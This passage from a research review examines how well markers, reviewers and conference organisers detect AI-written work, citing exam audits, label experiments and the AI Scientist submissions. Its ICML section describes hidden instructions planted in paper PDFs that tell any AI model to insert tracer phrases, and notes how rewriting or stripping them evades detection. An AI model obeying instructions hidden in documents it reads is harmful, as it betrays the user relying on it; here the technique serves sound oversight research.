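Longer texts offer more clues, which probably explains part of the gap. The urology abstracts averaged about 290 words. But length isn't enough on its own. Cheng and colleagues used introductions of around 500 to 600 words, and their specialists still failed. Tripling the length of the Turing test conversations didn't help the judges either. A proper test would give the same readers short and long versions of a text, and none of these experiments did that.

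Genre may affect detection as much as length does. News articles contain people and quotations, and AI models tend to invent both in recognisable ways. About two-thirds of the GPT-4o and Claude articles in Russell and colleagues' study mentioned someone called Emily or Sarah. A medical abstract has a fixed structure and no named people, so it contains fewer clues that a model wrote it.

The inexperienced freelancers couldn't recognise text from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so better models don't explain why ordinary readers fail. Better models could still reduce the experts' advantage. The experts' average confidence fell from 4.4 to 4.2 when they moved from GPT-4o to o1-Pro, and one expert was completely lost. The experts' results are weak evidence of how well they would do with the models of late 2026.

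#### Feedback

Feedback explains little of the gap, because the experts received none during the experiment, though they may have had something like it beforehand. Someone who prompts a model and edits the result always knows that the text is AI-generated, and so gets hundreds of correctly labelled examples, which markers rarely get.

### People and frontier models on the same task

Russell and colleagues also gave their 300 articles to two general-purpose AI models, GPT-4o and o1, with several prompts. The table shows each model's best result. For comparison, it includes a newer model's result from November 2026, when Desai and colleagues tested frontier models on a different and much larger collection.

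| Judge | AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers (first 60 articles) | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| Average expert | 87% | 5.6% |
| Majority of five experts | 99.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | 78% | 10.7% |
| o1, best prompt | 54% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (other texts) | 97% | 0.01% |

In early 2025, the average expert was clearly better at detecting AI articles than either general-purpose model. GPT-4o detected nearly all the ordinary AI articles but only 3% of the disguised ones, even when its prompt included the experts' list of clues.

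The models have since improved quickly. On one fixed sample of documents, Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, GPT-5.2 with 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 94%. They tested no human judges, so the comparison with the experts is indirect, and their documents may have been easier to judge than the disguised articles. But frontier models outperform inexperienced readers by so much that a different choice of texts is unlikely to reverse the result.

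The models do worse on human writing that AI has edited. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the prose in 81% of texts that combined human ideas with AI wording, compared with 97% of entirely AI-generated texts. The models may also have higher false-alarm rates on recent work. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of the news articles that were published after its release and that Pangram classified as human. Nobody could verify who wrote those articles, so some of the flags may have been correct.

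An audit needs to establish whether overseers can consult a chatbot, because a marker who pastes each suspicious essay into a frontier model could go from chance to near-perfect accuracy. The audit would then mostly measure how often she does this. In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written a story it had published, and many people mocked it for this. Desai and colleagues argue that the magazine was only a few months early in asking a chatbot.

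### What a label changes

The experiments so far hide a text's origin. Others change the label and measure how readers judge the same words.

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University varied both who wrote a story and how it was labelled in a study that Cambridge University Press published in August 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. Each story carried a label, sometimes false, identifying its author as human or AI. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Readers also gave higher ratings to stories they believed people had written, and the highest ratings went to AI stories labelled as human.

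The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that only four in ten participants correctly identified the AI stories. That figure doesn't show how well they could tell AI stories from human ones without the share of human stories they mistook for AI. The preference for AI stories is also less certain than the number of readers suggests, because the study used only three stories of each kind. The evidence for the label effect is stronger because it compares readers of the same stories.

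#### How large the penalty is

The penalty for an AI label depends heavily on what people are rating. The label made little difference when people rated the text of break-up advice in Festor and colleagues' study, but it lowered ratings of the email sender in Zhu and Molnar's study by 1.3 standard deviations. People in the email study were rating the sender's sincerity and intelligence, and an AI-written thank-you note does give them reason to doubt both. Markers and admissions officers judge both the work and the person behind it, so their reactions could resemble either result.

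Readers' reactions also depend on how much they think the AI did. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) summarises several earlier experiments on this. Readers marked down AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing, and an "AI-generated" label on a headline did most harm when readers took it to mean no person had been involved. A line saying AI tools had helped with a news article lowered ratings only slightly.

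In at least one setting, readers did not mark down text they knew involved AI. Machine-learning experts rated three versions of a scientific abstract, one written by people, one written by an AI model and one edited by AI. Experts who were told how each version was produced rated all three higher than those who had to guess, and most often chose the AI-edited version. People who work on AI may be unusually well disposed towards it. Having to guess may also lower ratings, because a reader who doesn't know the source can suspect every version.

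Justin Berg and colleagues found that readers who believed AI was involved in a piece of creative writing found identical text less authentic and enjoyed it less. This bias seems hard to reduce. The researchers tried telling the story from a different perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but Berg reports in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that nothing reliably reduced the bias.

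#### Why labels have this effect

A label may change how people read a text as well as how they score it. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read the same metaphors, attributed to either a famous poet or a computer program. They understood the metaphors attributed to the poet faster, found them more meaningful and came up with richer interpretations. If suspecting that an essay is machine-written affects a marker's reading in the same way, telling her to ignore her suspicion when she chooses the mark may be too late.

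The gap between labels could mean that people dislike AI work or that they give extra credit to human work. The title of *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023) supports the second explanation. Telling the two apart requires a group that sees no label, which Zhu and Molnar's experiment included. The "human" label didn't improve how people judged the emails in that experiment, so the "AI" label accounted for the whole gap. The reverse could easily be true in a forum where everyone already suspects AI, and proof of a human author might then improve how people judge the work.

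### Suspicion without a label

People at work rarely see an AI label, so what they suspect matters more than how they react to one. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* looked for suspicions that readers raised without being asked about AI, using 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books in eight categories. An AI model scored how strongly each review suggested that AI had written the book. It classed 38 reviews (4.4%) as allegations, although two of these turned out to make no such claim.

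The accusations appeared in 13 of 37 critical reviews (35%) of books about generative AI, compared with between 0.8% and 5.7% in each of the other seven categories. Reading about AI may make readers more likely to suspect its use, but those books may also contain more AI-generated text. Self-published books attracted more suspicion than books from established publishers, which fits the second explanation.

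At least two of the accusations were false, because the books were published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT. One reviewer complained that a 2019 book "read like copied from ChatGPT". Seven of the 36 genuine accusations included no evidence, and the most common evidence in the others was prose style and shallow content. Reviewers seem to have started using "AI-generated" to mean that a book is bland.

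Several reviewers of gardening books had better grounds for suspicion, such as pictures that looked AI-generated or an author who didn't seem to exist. By contrast, all six accusations in computer security were against guides to certification exams, which are formulaic because they follow a published syllabus. A marker could be just as unfairly suspicious of a student who has learned to answer in a set structure.

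These accusations were unprompted, like the flags in an audit, but nobody knows which of the books were AI-generated, so the accusations can't be used to calculate a hit rate. The study also sampled the critical reviews that Amazon's users had found most helpful, so 4.4% isn't the share of readers who were suspicious. Books could also sell despite suspicion. The most accused book still averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its 18 sampled critical reviews alleged AI authorship.

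### Disclosure statements, tested on AI reviewers

Academic authors increasingly have to disclose their use of AI. From 2027, every paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR must include a section on how its authors used AI. Leysen and colleagues used AI reviewers instead of people to test whether this section alone changes a paper's rating.

They took 150 real submissions and replaced the AI-use section with versions ranging from "no AI" to a statement that AI had done everything. Everything else in each paper stayed the same. Six AI models then reviewed the papers on ICLR's scale of 0 to 10. These are the average changes in rating, compared with the "no AI" statement, when the models gave a rating without first writing a review:

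| AI reviewer | AI polished the writing | AI agent ran the research | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.52 |

Disclosing AI help with the writing made no significant difference to any model's scores, and neither did disclosing help with code or research among the models given those statements. Saying that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments lowered scores from three of the six models. Every model gave lower scores to papers described as produced by AI alone.

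Gemini 3.8 Flash's penalty shrank from more than four points to half a point when the model had to write a review before rating the paper. Describing the paper's strengths and weaknesses may have tied the rating more closely to the paper's content.

Small average penalties can still change decisions. In a simulated conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers, the researchers added the agent statement to one accepted paper at a time. With the three reviewers that penalised the statement, this caused 8 to 18% of the accepted papers to be rejected, on top of those that a second review would have rejected anyway.

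Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. Their design could test this, but only with reviewers who had agreed to take part, because most of the papers would have to carry a false statement about their authors' conduct.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

The clearest reason to expect worse detection at work is that nobody has told the overseer to look for machine text. One study in Ramos's review measured the effect of a warning on 21 women who held text conversations with a person or an AI system. They identified their partner correctly 85% of the time when they knew beforehand that it might be an AI system, but only 52% of the time when they didn't know and had to answer afterwards. The study is tiny, but the 33-point gap is far larger than most of the differences between models.

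An overseer who recognises AI text as well as a laboratory judge may still report much less of it, because she has other things to look for and an accusation can lead to a hearing or an angry author. In some workplaces AI items are also rare, which would make her less likely to report them.

The AI texts used in experiments are often easier to spot than the ones people hand in. The urology abstracts were a chatbot's unedited first attempts. Someone who wants to deceive an overseer can try several prompts, mix in their own sentences and remove anything that sounds wrong.

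Some experiments, though, make the task harder than it is at work by removing mistakes that could give machine text away. A marker may catch an essay because it cites an invented book, and Amazon's reviewers noticed authors who didn't exist. The urology prompt included an instruction not to invent results, and Loth and colleagues checked that their AI-written news was factually consistent. Such experiments test only whether people can recognise a style.

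Overseers also have information that an anonymous text doesn't contain. The students in the Turing test were fooled less often than the online workers, possibly because they could ask fellow students about campus life or current slang. A tutor who knows her students has a similar advantage, and a marker with forty answers to the same question may notice that three share an unusual structure. The marker can also show a doubtful script to a colleague, although the urologists' lack of agreement suggests this helps only if the colleague has some skill at spotting machine text.

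Finally, the average participant may not represent a particular overseer well. In a department of twenty markers, one or two may edit AI-generated text regularly and recognise most of it, while the rest guess. The department's average hit rate would be mediocre, and whether a given essay aroused suspicion would depend largely on who marked it.

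## Exam markers

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest thing so far to a true audit of graders. In the summer of 2023, two of the researchers submitted GPT-4's answers to psychology exams at the University of Reading under the names of 33 invented students. The markers, unaware of this, graded these scripts along with everyone else's.

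The invented students took exams in five modules across all three years of the degree. Their scripts made up about 5% of each module's total:

| Module | Type of exam | Real scripts | AI scripts | AI scripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, A | Short answers | 295 | 16 | 1 |
| First year, B | Short answers | 294 | 16 | 2 |
| Second year, A | Short answers | 253 | 14 | 1 |
| Second year, B | Essay | 250 | 14 | 0 |
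| Final year | Essay | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,134 | 63 | 4 |

Students took all these exams at home. They had two and a half hours to write four answers of up to 200 words each, or eight hours to write a 1,500-word essay. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a one-line instruction to cite the literature and write a certain number of words. When an essay was too short, they told GPT-4 to continue and joined the pieces without adding transitions. They deleted any reference lists, varied the style of the essays' headings, and otherwise changed nothing. They kept every answer, including the weak ones. Real cheats would probably take more trouble, so Scarfe and colleagues think their scripts were easier to detect than most.

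The markers had reason to be alert, because ChatGPT was in the news every day and the department had discussed it in meetings. In its misconduct guidance, the department told markers to look for answers that seemed too good for an undergraduate under time pressure, material the module hadn't covered, and references that didn't support the claims they were cited for. The marking software had no AI detector, but some markers ran suspicious answers through online ones.

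The head of the university's ethics committee read the full plan and decided that it was quality assurance, which needed no ethics review. Scarfe and colleagues then got approval from the pro-vice-chancellor for education, the teaching deans and the head of their department, among others. The university paid extra markers to cover the additional scripts, and the study used only exams where this was possible. Afterwards the researchers invited all the markers to two sessions, chaired by the head of department, to explain the study and hear their views. None of the markers had noticed the study, and the researchers found them very supportive, although some may have felt awkward objecting in front of their own manager.

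### Four flags

Markers flagged four of the 63 AI scripts (6%), so 94% went undetected. The researchers counted flags for any kind of misconduct or poor practice, and only two of the four mentioned AI. If only those two are counted, 97% of the scripts went undetected.

With only 63 scripts, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the scripts as independent when many shared a question and some must have shared a marker. The short-answer exams offered six questions, so in a module with 16 invented students, GPT-4 answered each question about eleven times. Wani, Liem and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of Assessment Types to AI-Generated Content*, gave ChatGPT the same prompt from different accounts and got answers so similar that they feared a marker would recognise them. A Reading marker who read several GPT-4 answers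 to one question had a clue that she wouldn't have had with a single cheat.

All four flags were in the short-answer exams, but this is weak evidence that AI-written essays are harder to detect. Short-answer scripts made up 46 of the 63, so four flags assigned at random would all land among them 27% of the time.

More seriously, Scarfe and colleagues don't report how many real students' scripts the markers flagged, so nobody can calculate the markers' sensitivity (d′). If the markers flagged 11 of the 1,134 real scripts, or 1%, their d′ was about 0.8. They would then be as good at telling the scripts apart as the marker in the earlier example who flagged 30% of AI essays and 10% of human ones, but far more reluctant to flag a script. If they flagged 72 real scripts, their d′ was zero. Scarfe and colleagues mention that markers reported suspected misconduct only a few times, which fits the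 first case better. Some of the real students' scripts that the markers flagged may also have been AI-written.

The researchers report no identification test after the marking. Such a test could have helped to show whether the markers missed the AI scripts or noticed some and did not report them. The university's second check was unlikely to catch what the first marker missed. A moderator read the failed scripts, the scripts that a marker had flagged, and a random selection of the rest, so an AI script with a good mark and no flag could reach a moderator only through that selection.

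### Half a class higher

On average, the AI scripts scored about five marks out of 100 higher than the students' scripts, or just over half a degree class. In one first-year module the advantage was nearly a full class. The AI scripts scored lower than the students' only in the final-year module. Scarfe and colleagues think GPT-4 may have done poorly at the more abstract reasoning expected there, but they draw no firm conclusion from three scripts.

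Their best-known figure is an 83.4% chance that the AI scripts in a module would outperform an equal number of randomly chosen student scripts. The researchers compared the median mark of each group, so this is not the chance that one AI script would beat one student script. The figure is also an average across five modules, and the chance was nearly 100% in four of them but 19% in the final-year one. An easier figure to interpret is the 16% of student scripts that scored above the median AI script in the same module.

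The researchers left the four flagged scripts out of their grade charts, and they don't mention doing anything similar for real students. If the flagged scripts had low marks, leaving them out made GPT-4's grades look slightly better. The effect would be small because removing two scripts from a group of 16 can move the median by only about one place in the ranking.

Some of the real students had probably used AI too. Scarfe and colleagues think its use must have been widespread, which would make the student scripts contaminated controls and AI work's true advantage larger than measured. They also consider the opposite argument, that AI scripts could hardly have stood out if many students were using the same tool, and reply that students may have made the AI's answers worse by editing them.

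GPT-4's answers may have been better than the students', so these results don't show that the markers were biased towards AI work. Either way, the university has a problem, because a student who pasted the question into GPT-4 would usually have gained marks with little risk of being caught.

### Audits at other universities

Three other teams have put AI scripts into real exams without telling the markers. In the University of Wollongong's *I got generative AI to attempt an undergraduate law exam*, the law lecturer Armin Alimardani describes testing five tutors who were marking a criminal law final taken by 225 students. He and his research assistant copied ten AI answers by hand into official exam booklets, under false names, and each tutor marked two. When he interviewed the tutors afterwards, none had suspected that AI had written any of the answers.

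The students sat this exam under supervision, so their scripts were almost certainly their own. But supervision also gave the tutors little reason to suspect AI when they opened a handwritten booklet. According to Alimardani's journal article, *Generative artificial intelligence vs law students*, the tutors were interviewed after he had told them about the AI papers, so their answers depended on what they remembered and were willing to admit. Even if every tutor answered accurately, zero detections in ten scripts is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 30%.

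The marks were very different from those at Reading. The five answers produced by pasting in the question beat only 4.3% of students on average, and three of them failed. Another five, produced with detailed prompts and legal material, beat 39.9% of students on average. The best of these scored 78%, compared with a student average of 66%.

*Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (Ding, Soldà and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models at ETH Zurich. Third-year computer science students had two weeks for each of two take-home exams, which had four exercises each. The researchers added one set of answers by GPT-4o and one by o1-preview, an early reasoning model, to the 134 student submissions for the first exam and the 122 for the second. After the grading, they asked the graders for permission to use the results, and all agreed.

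The grader of one exercise had voiced suspicion while marking. The other graders reported that they couldn't tell the AI answers from students' answers even after learning which ones they were. But Ding and colleagues had picked the best of three AI attempts at each exercise. They had also removed repeated questions, surplus headings and bullet points, because they found the raw answers easy to distinguish from students' work. The audit therefore tested whether graders noticed AI mathematics in a student's format. A student who submitted a model's first answer unedited might have fared worse.

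GPT-4o narrowly failed both exams. The newer o1-preview passed both, beating 36% of students in the first and 58% in the second. Several graders complained that the AI answers took longer to mark, because they had to disprove confident, wrong arguments step by step. The extra work didn't make them suspect AI, perhaps because students also write confident, wrong proofs.

*Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues, 2025) was designed to measure only the marks that AI answers would receive in exams at University College London. The researchers had ChatGPT answer all eight first-year mathematics exams in March 2025, copied its answers by hand into 40 scripts, and submitted them for marking with the students' scripts. As far as they know, the markers were unaware of the AI scripts. The AI answers averaged 71.1 and those of the 128 students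 69.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This is the cleanest of the four comparisons of marks, because the students had sat supervised exams and the researchers didn't select the best AI answers. The averages don't show how much the results differed between subjects. ChatGPT scored 86 in multivariable calculus, where students averaged 64, but 54 in integration, where students averaged 67. Its marks were also much less spread out than the students' in every subject, which can make pass rates misleading.

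ChatGPT lost marks in integration because it relied on results that students normally meet in their third year. Reading had told its markers that material from outside the course was one of the signs to look for. The London markers evidently noticed the outside material, since they took marks off for it, but Walker and colleagues didn't study whether it made anyone suspicious.

The newest model in any of these audits is the March 2025 version of ChatGPT. The audits are therefore weak evidence about scripts from the models students use in late 2026, which make fewer of the errors for which the older models lost marks.

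### When markers are asked about origin

Researchers have more often told markers what to look for. In 2025 Fiedler and Döpke asked 63 university lecturers to judge passages resembling German student theses. According to Ramos, the lecturers recognised 57% of the AI passages and 64% of the human ones. *DEDICAITE*, another test of university teachers, produced a similar result. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) reports that four reviewers did better with physics research proposals written by people and by ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, but that is too few reviewers to show that newer models have become easier to recognise.

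| Test | AI work recognised | Human work wrongly suspected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiedler and Döpke | 57% | 36% | 0.5 |
| *DEDICAITE* | 58% | 28% | 0.8 |
| Physics proposals | 79% | 28% | 1.4 |

Schoolteachers have done no better than the lecturers. In *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024), neither novice nor experienced teachers could tell ChatGPT's essays from students' essays. Ramos's review also includes 20 teachers of English as a second language who had only a 28% chance of recognising a machine translation. That is well below guessing, so they must have had a mistaken idea of what machine translation looks like.

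The hit rates in the table are about ten times Reading's, but the lecturers also suspected about a third of the human work. If Reading's markers had done that, they would have reported several hundred real students. The higher hit rates therefore don't mean that markers are ten times as perceptive when someone asks them. As the calculation above showed, Reading's 6% is compatible with a d′ of 0.8, the same as in *DEDICAITE*.

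#### Physics essays and physics code

Two experiments at Durham University measured both the marks given to work and judgments of whether a human or AI wrote it. In *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays* (Yeadon, Agra and colleagues, 2024), five experienced markers each graded 60 submissions of five short essays. Students had written half of the submissions before ChatGPT's release, and GPT-4 had written the rest. The markers guessed the origin of the work only after grading it.

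The student submissions averaged 66.9 and the AI ones 65.7. The researchers treated the 300 marks as independent, although they came from only 60 submissions, so their test understates the uncertainty. But *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) also found nearly equal marks at Durham, where human markers gave student essays an average of 66.2 and AI essays 66.4. AI models marking those essays consistently gave the AI-written ones lower scores, so a university that switched to AI marking might penalise AI-written work when its human markers don't.

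The five markers in the essay experiment correctly judged whether a student or an AI had written an essay between 57% and 68% of the time. They tended to suspect AI when an essay had dashes or numbered points. Students had written one in three of the essays they labelled "definitely AI".

In the other experiment, *A comparison of Human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance* (Yeadon, Testrow and Peach, 2024), three markers assessed graphs that students and AI models had produced in a programming course. The markers identified the origin correctly 85% of the time. They more often judged better work to be human, and the students' work was much better, averaging about 91% against 81% for GPT-4 with carefully prepared instructions. A marker could have done well just by calling the poor submissions AI, but that strategy would have failed at Reading, where the AI scripts were usually better.

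The students' code dated from 2023–24, so these controls may be contaminated.

#### Training and suspicion

The Open University's *Developing robust assessment in the light of Generative AI developments* tested whether training helps markers detect AI-written scripts. Forty-three markers graded batches of five student scripts and three AI scripts, without knowing the split, and flagged any script they thought AI had written. They then took a short online course on the hallmarks of AI writing and marked another batch.

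After the course, markers caught considerably more AI scripts but also wrongly flagged many more students. Greater willingness to flag scripts would be enough to produce this pattern, though the markers may also have become better at telling AI scripts from students' own. They felt more confident and better able to explain a gut feeling, but they began to see the hallmarks of AI everywhere. Deciding who had written each script also added substantially to their workload. The researchers concluded that looking for hallmarks isn't a workable way to detect AI.

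Kofinas, Tsay and Pike (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on academic integrity of authentic assessments*, gave markers at two British universities genuine business assignments, versions that ChatGPT had modified, and others that it had written from scratch. The markers generally couldn't tell them apart, but knowing that AI might be involved changed how they marked. This is a reason to trust Reading's marks more than those from experiments whose participants know what is being studied.

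The Open University has since moved away from detection. Its *Generative AI and Assessment toolkit v2* (2026) tells staff to assume students have powerful AI tools and to set tasks that require students to show their own reasoning.

### Students who are wrongly suspected

If markers suspected about a third of honest work, as Fiedler and Döpke's lecturers did, they would suspect about 14 of every forty honest scripts. Most of these suspicions would probably never become accusations, but a suspicious marker may still take marks off. The harm would be worse if the suspicions fell mainly on certain kinds of students. There is little direct evidence on this, though the signs markers rely on suggest who is at risk.

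NCFE's *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University* reports that the university's researchers found the hallmarks of AI in students' own answers, particularly those of weaker students. NCFE, the educational charity that funded the study, recommends that a student whose answer shows these hallmarks should get help with study skills before any misconduct process, because the help is useful whether or not AI wrote the answer.

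Guidance like Reading's puts able students at risk too, because it tells markers to question work that seems too good. In *Generative AI tools in reflective essays*, a teaching assistant reported an essay because part of it was "posh" and read like a postgraduate's work, while the rest read like a first-year student's. The assistant may have been right, but a first-year student could produce the same contrast by working hardest on the introduction or asking a friend to polish it.

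Treating a wide vocabulary as a sign of AI use could be especially unfair to students writing in a second language, if markers expect plain English from them. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared the variety of vocabulary in essays by 240 people, half of them native English speakers, and in 120 essays by four versions of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's vocabulary was more varied than people's, but native and non-native speakers didn't differ significantly. A wide vocabulary is therefore no more suspicious in a second-language student than in anyone else. However, the participants wrote online and unsupervised, and any who used AI would have made the two groups look more alike.

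Scarfe and colleagues cite 2023 evidence that AI detectors wrongly flagged non-native writers more often than native ones. The Reading markers who ran suspicious answers through online detectors could have unknowingly repeated that bias.

An audit could measure wrongful suspicion more cleanly than detection. Where markers see students' names, a researcher could adapt Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment by putting different names on the same genuine essay from before ChatGPT and counting how often markers suspect AI under each name. Anonymous marking prevents bias based on names, but a marker can still react to a student's prose. To test for that, the researcher would need genuine essays of similar quality by students from different groups.

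Either test would need many scripts, because markers rarely flag anyone. Detecting a difference between wrongful flag rates of 2% in one group and 4% in another would take about 1,140 scripts from each group, but Reading's five modules had 1,134 real scripts in total.

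## Peer reviewers and conference organisers

Academic publishing has two layers of overseers. Peer reviewers judge papers, and organisers judge the reviews. At a large machine-learning conference, the organisers include area chairs, who read the reviews of a batch of papers and recommend which to accept. Both reviewers and organisers can receive AI-generated text, because authors can use AI to write papers and reviewers can use it to write reviews.

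### Three papers by the AI Scientist

In early 2025 the company Sakana AI and academics at Oxford and the University of British Columbia submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at ICLR. Their system, the AI Scientist, combines several language models to generate research ideas, run the experiments in code and write up the results. The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB), was looking for negative results in deep learning and received 43 submissions, including these three.

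One of the AI papers reported that a method for training neural networks hadn't worked. Reviewers gave it 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in the top 45% of submissions and above the average score needed for acceptance. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted. The team had agreed with the organisers beforehand to withdraw all three papers whatever happened, because the field had no settled rules on publishing AI-written research. ICLR's leadership had given permission, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia had approved the study.

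The organisers never made a final decision on the paper because it was withdrawn. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers thought the withdrawn paper would very likely have been accepted. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) adds that they could, in theory, still have rejected it.

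#### What the reviewers knew

The team's published accounts seem inconsistent about whether this test was covert. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report twice in their preprint that reviewers heard in advance that some submissions might be AI-generated, but between those two passages they report that reviewers learned of the experiment only after peer review. Lu and colleagues, writing in *Nature* a year later, report only the advance warning.

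The workshop's instructions show that the *Nature* version is right. ICBINB's *reviewer guidelines* told reviewers that 3 of the 43 submissions were AI-generated and gave them until 11 February to opt out of reviewing such papers. Reviews weren't due until 28 February. The stray sentence in the preprint may mean that reviewers found out only afterwards which papers were AI-written.

Reviewers had advance notice of the test, and the notice was unusually specific. A reviewer with three randomly assigned papers could work out that she had a 20% chance of getting at least one written by AI. The opt-out may also have changed who did the reviewing, since the people who most disliked AI papers were the most likely to use it.

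#### Why the test can't measure detection

The guidelines asked reviewers to assess each paper's rigour, novelty, clarity and fit with the workshop, but not who or what had written it. Yamada and colleagues reproduce two of the successful paper's three reviews, and neither mentions AI. But a reviewer who suspected AI had no particular reason to say so, because the organisers had already told reviewers that the submissions included AI-generated papers and that they had approved this.

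Even if reviewers had been asked to identify the AI-generated papers, three would be too few to measure how well they could do it. If they had missed all three, the true hit rate could still have been up to about 70%. Calculating a false-alarm rate would also require their guesses about the other 40 papers.

People also chose which papers to submit. The system produced about forty ideas, and the researchers picked three. They ran each idea through the system several times and submitted the best manuscript from each set, without editing it. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out. They say they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed peer review, not how often it would.

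Even as a test of quality, the result is less impressive than it sounds, because the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three papers each had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time. One acceptance out of three is below the workshop's average, though with so few papers this could easily be bad luck.

An audit of differential treatment would need far more papers. Detecting a drop in acceptance from 70% to 60% would take about 350 papers of each kind, by the formula used for letters to legislators. Reviewers' decisions are also very noisy. In 2021 the conference NeurIPS had two committees independently judge the same papers, and according to Lu and colleagues, one committee rejected about half of what the other accepted.

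The reviews show what kind of evidence reviewers can miss. When the researchers examined the code behind the successful paper, they found that about 57% of the data overlapped between training and testing, which makes its results unreliable. They also found its description of the method misleading, because readers might think the method acted on the network's hidden states (its running memory of the input) when it acted on the representation of the input itself. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7, with a confidence of 4, made exactly this mistake when describing the method. Spotting these errors might have made a reviewer wonder whether AI wrote the paper, but it wouldn't have proved it, since human authors make such errors too.

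### Hidden instructions at ICML

In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found a way to identify AI-written reviews that didn't depend on people recognising them. Each reviewer worked under one of two policies, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Policy A banned AI completely, while Policy B let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or were happy with either.

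The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any AI model to include both phrases in its review. Someone reading the PDF normally wouldn't see the instruction, but a reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would usually submit both phrases without knowing it. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

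Choosing the phrases at random protects honest reviewers. Suppose someone writes a review unaided and happens to use ten phrases from the dictionary. The chance that both of the paper's phrases are among them is (10/170,000)², or about 1 in 290 million. Across 80,000 such reviews, the chance of even one false flag would be about 1 in 3,600. The organisers estimate this chance at 1 in 10,000 for all the reviews written under Policy A. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had found the hidden instruction and quoted it.

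The organisers found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool for using AI in more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", who were reviewing on behalf of their own paper. ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions.

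The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but this understates how many reviewers broke the rule. The method misses anyone who rewrites the chatbot's answer, removes the instruction or uses a model that ignores it, and the method was public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period. The total also includes reviews written under Policy B. If Policy A reviewers wrote half of all the reviews, for example, the organisers caught AI text in about 2% of Policy A reviews.

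### Whether area chairs had noticed

In the audits of exam markers, researchers knew which scripts were AI-written because they had planted them. ICML's method lets auditors identify AI-written text in real reviews without inventing a reviewer, adding to anyone's workload or relying on a detector to classify the prose.

Agarwal and colleagues don't report whether area chairs had complained about any of the 795 reviews before the organisers searched for the phrases. The share that had drawn complaints would give a hit rate for overseers doing their ordinary jobs. ICML may still be able to calculate it from its messages and records.

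The figure would need careful reading because the flagged reviews came from people who pasted in a chatbot's answer with little or no editing, so they were probably easier to spot than most AI reviews. Area chairs who had heard about the hidden instructions may also have left it to the organisers to catch AI reviews. A false-alarm rate would be harder to calculate, because the reviews used as controls would include AI reviews that the method missed.

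A conference could also use the phrases to test whether area chairs treat marked reviews differently. Each paper has several reviews, so a researcher could check whether area chairs followed the recommendations in marked reviews less often than those in unmarked reviews of the same paper. ICML deleted the 795 reviews, so they can't be used for this comparison. But ICML had put hidden instructions in every paper and acted only against Policy A reviewers, so marked reviews by Policy B reviewers presumably stayed in the system and may have influenced decisions.

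Some conferences rely on their area chairs to detect AI-generated reviews. For its 2026 conference, ICLR planned to sort reviews with detection software, then have area chairs and senior area chairs identify the poor or AI-generated ones. It invited authors to report such reviews confidentially, with evidence such as invented references or false claims. ICML's data could show how well area chairs identify such reviews.

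### Objections to hidden prompts at NeurIPS

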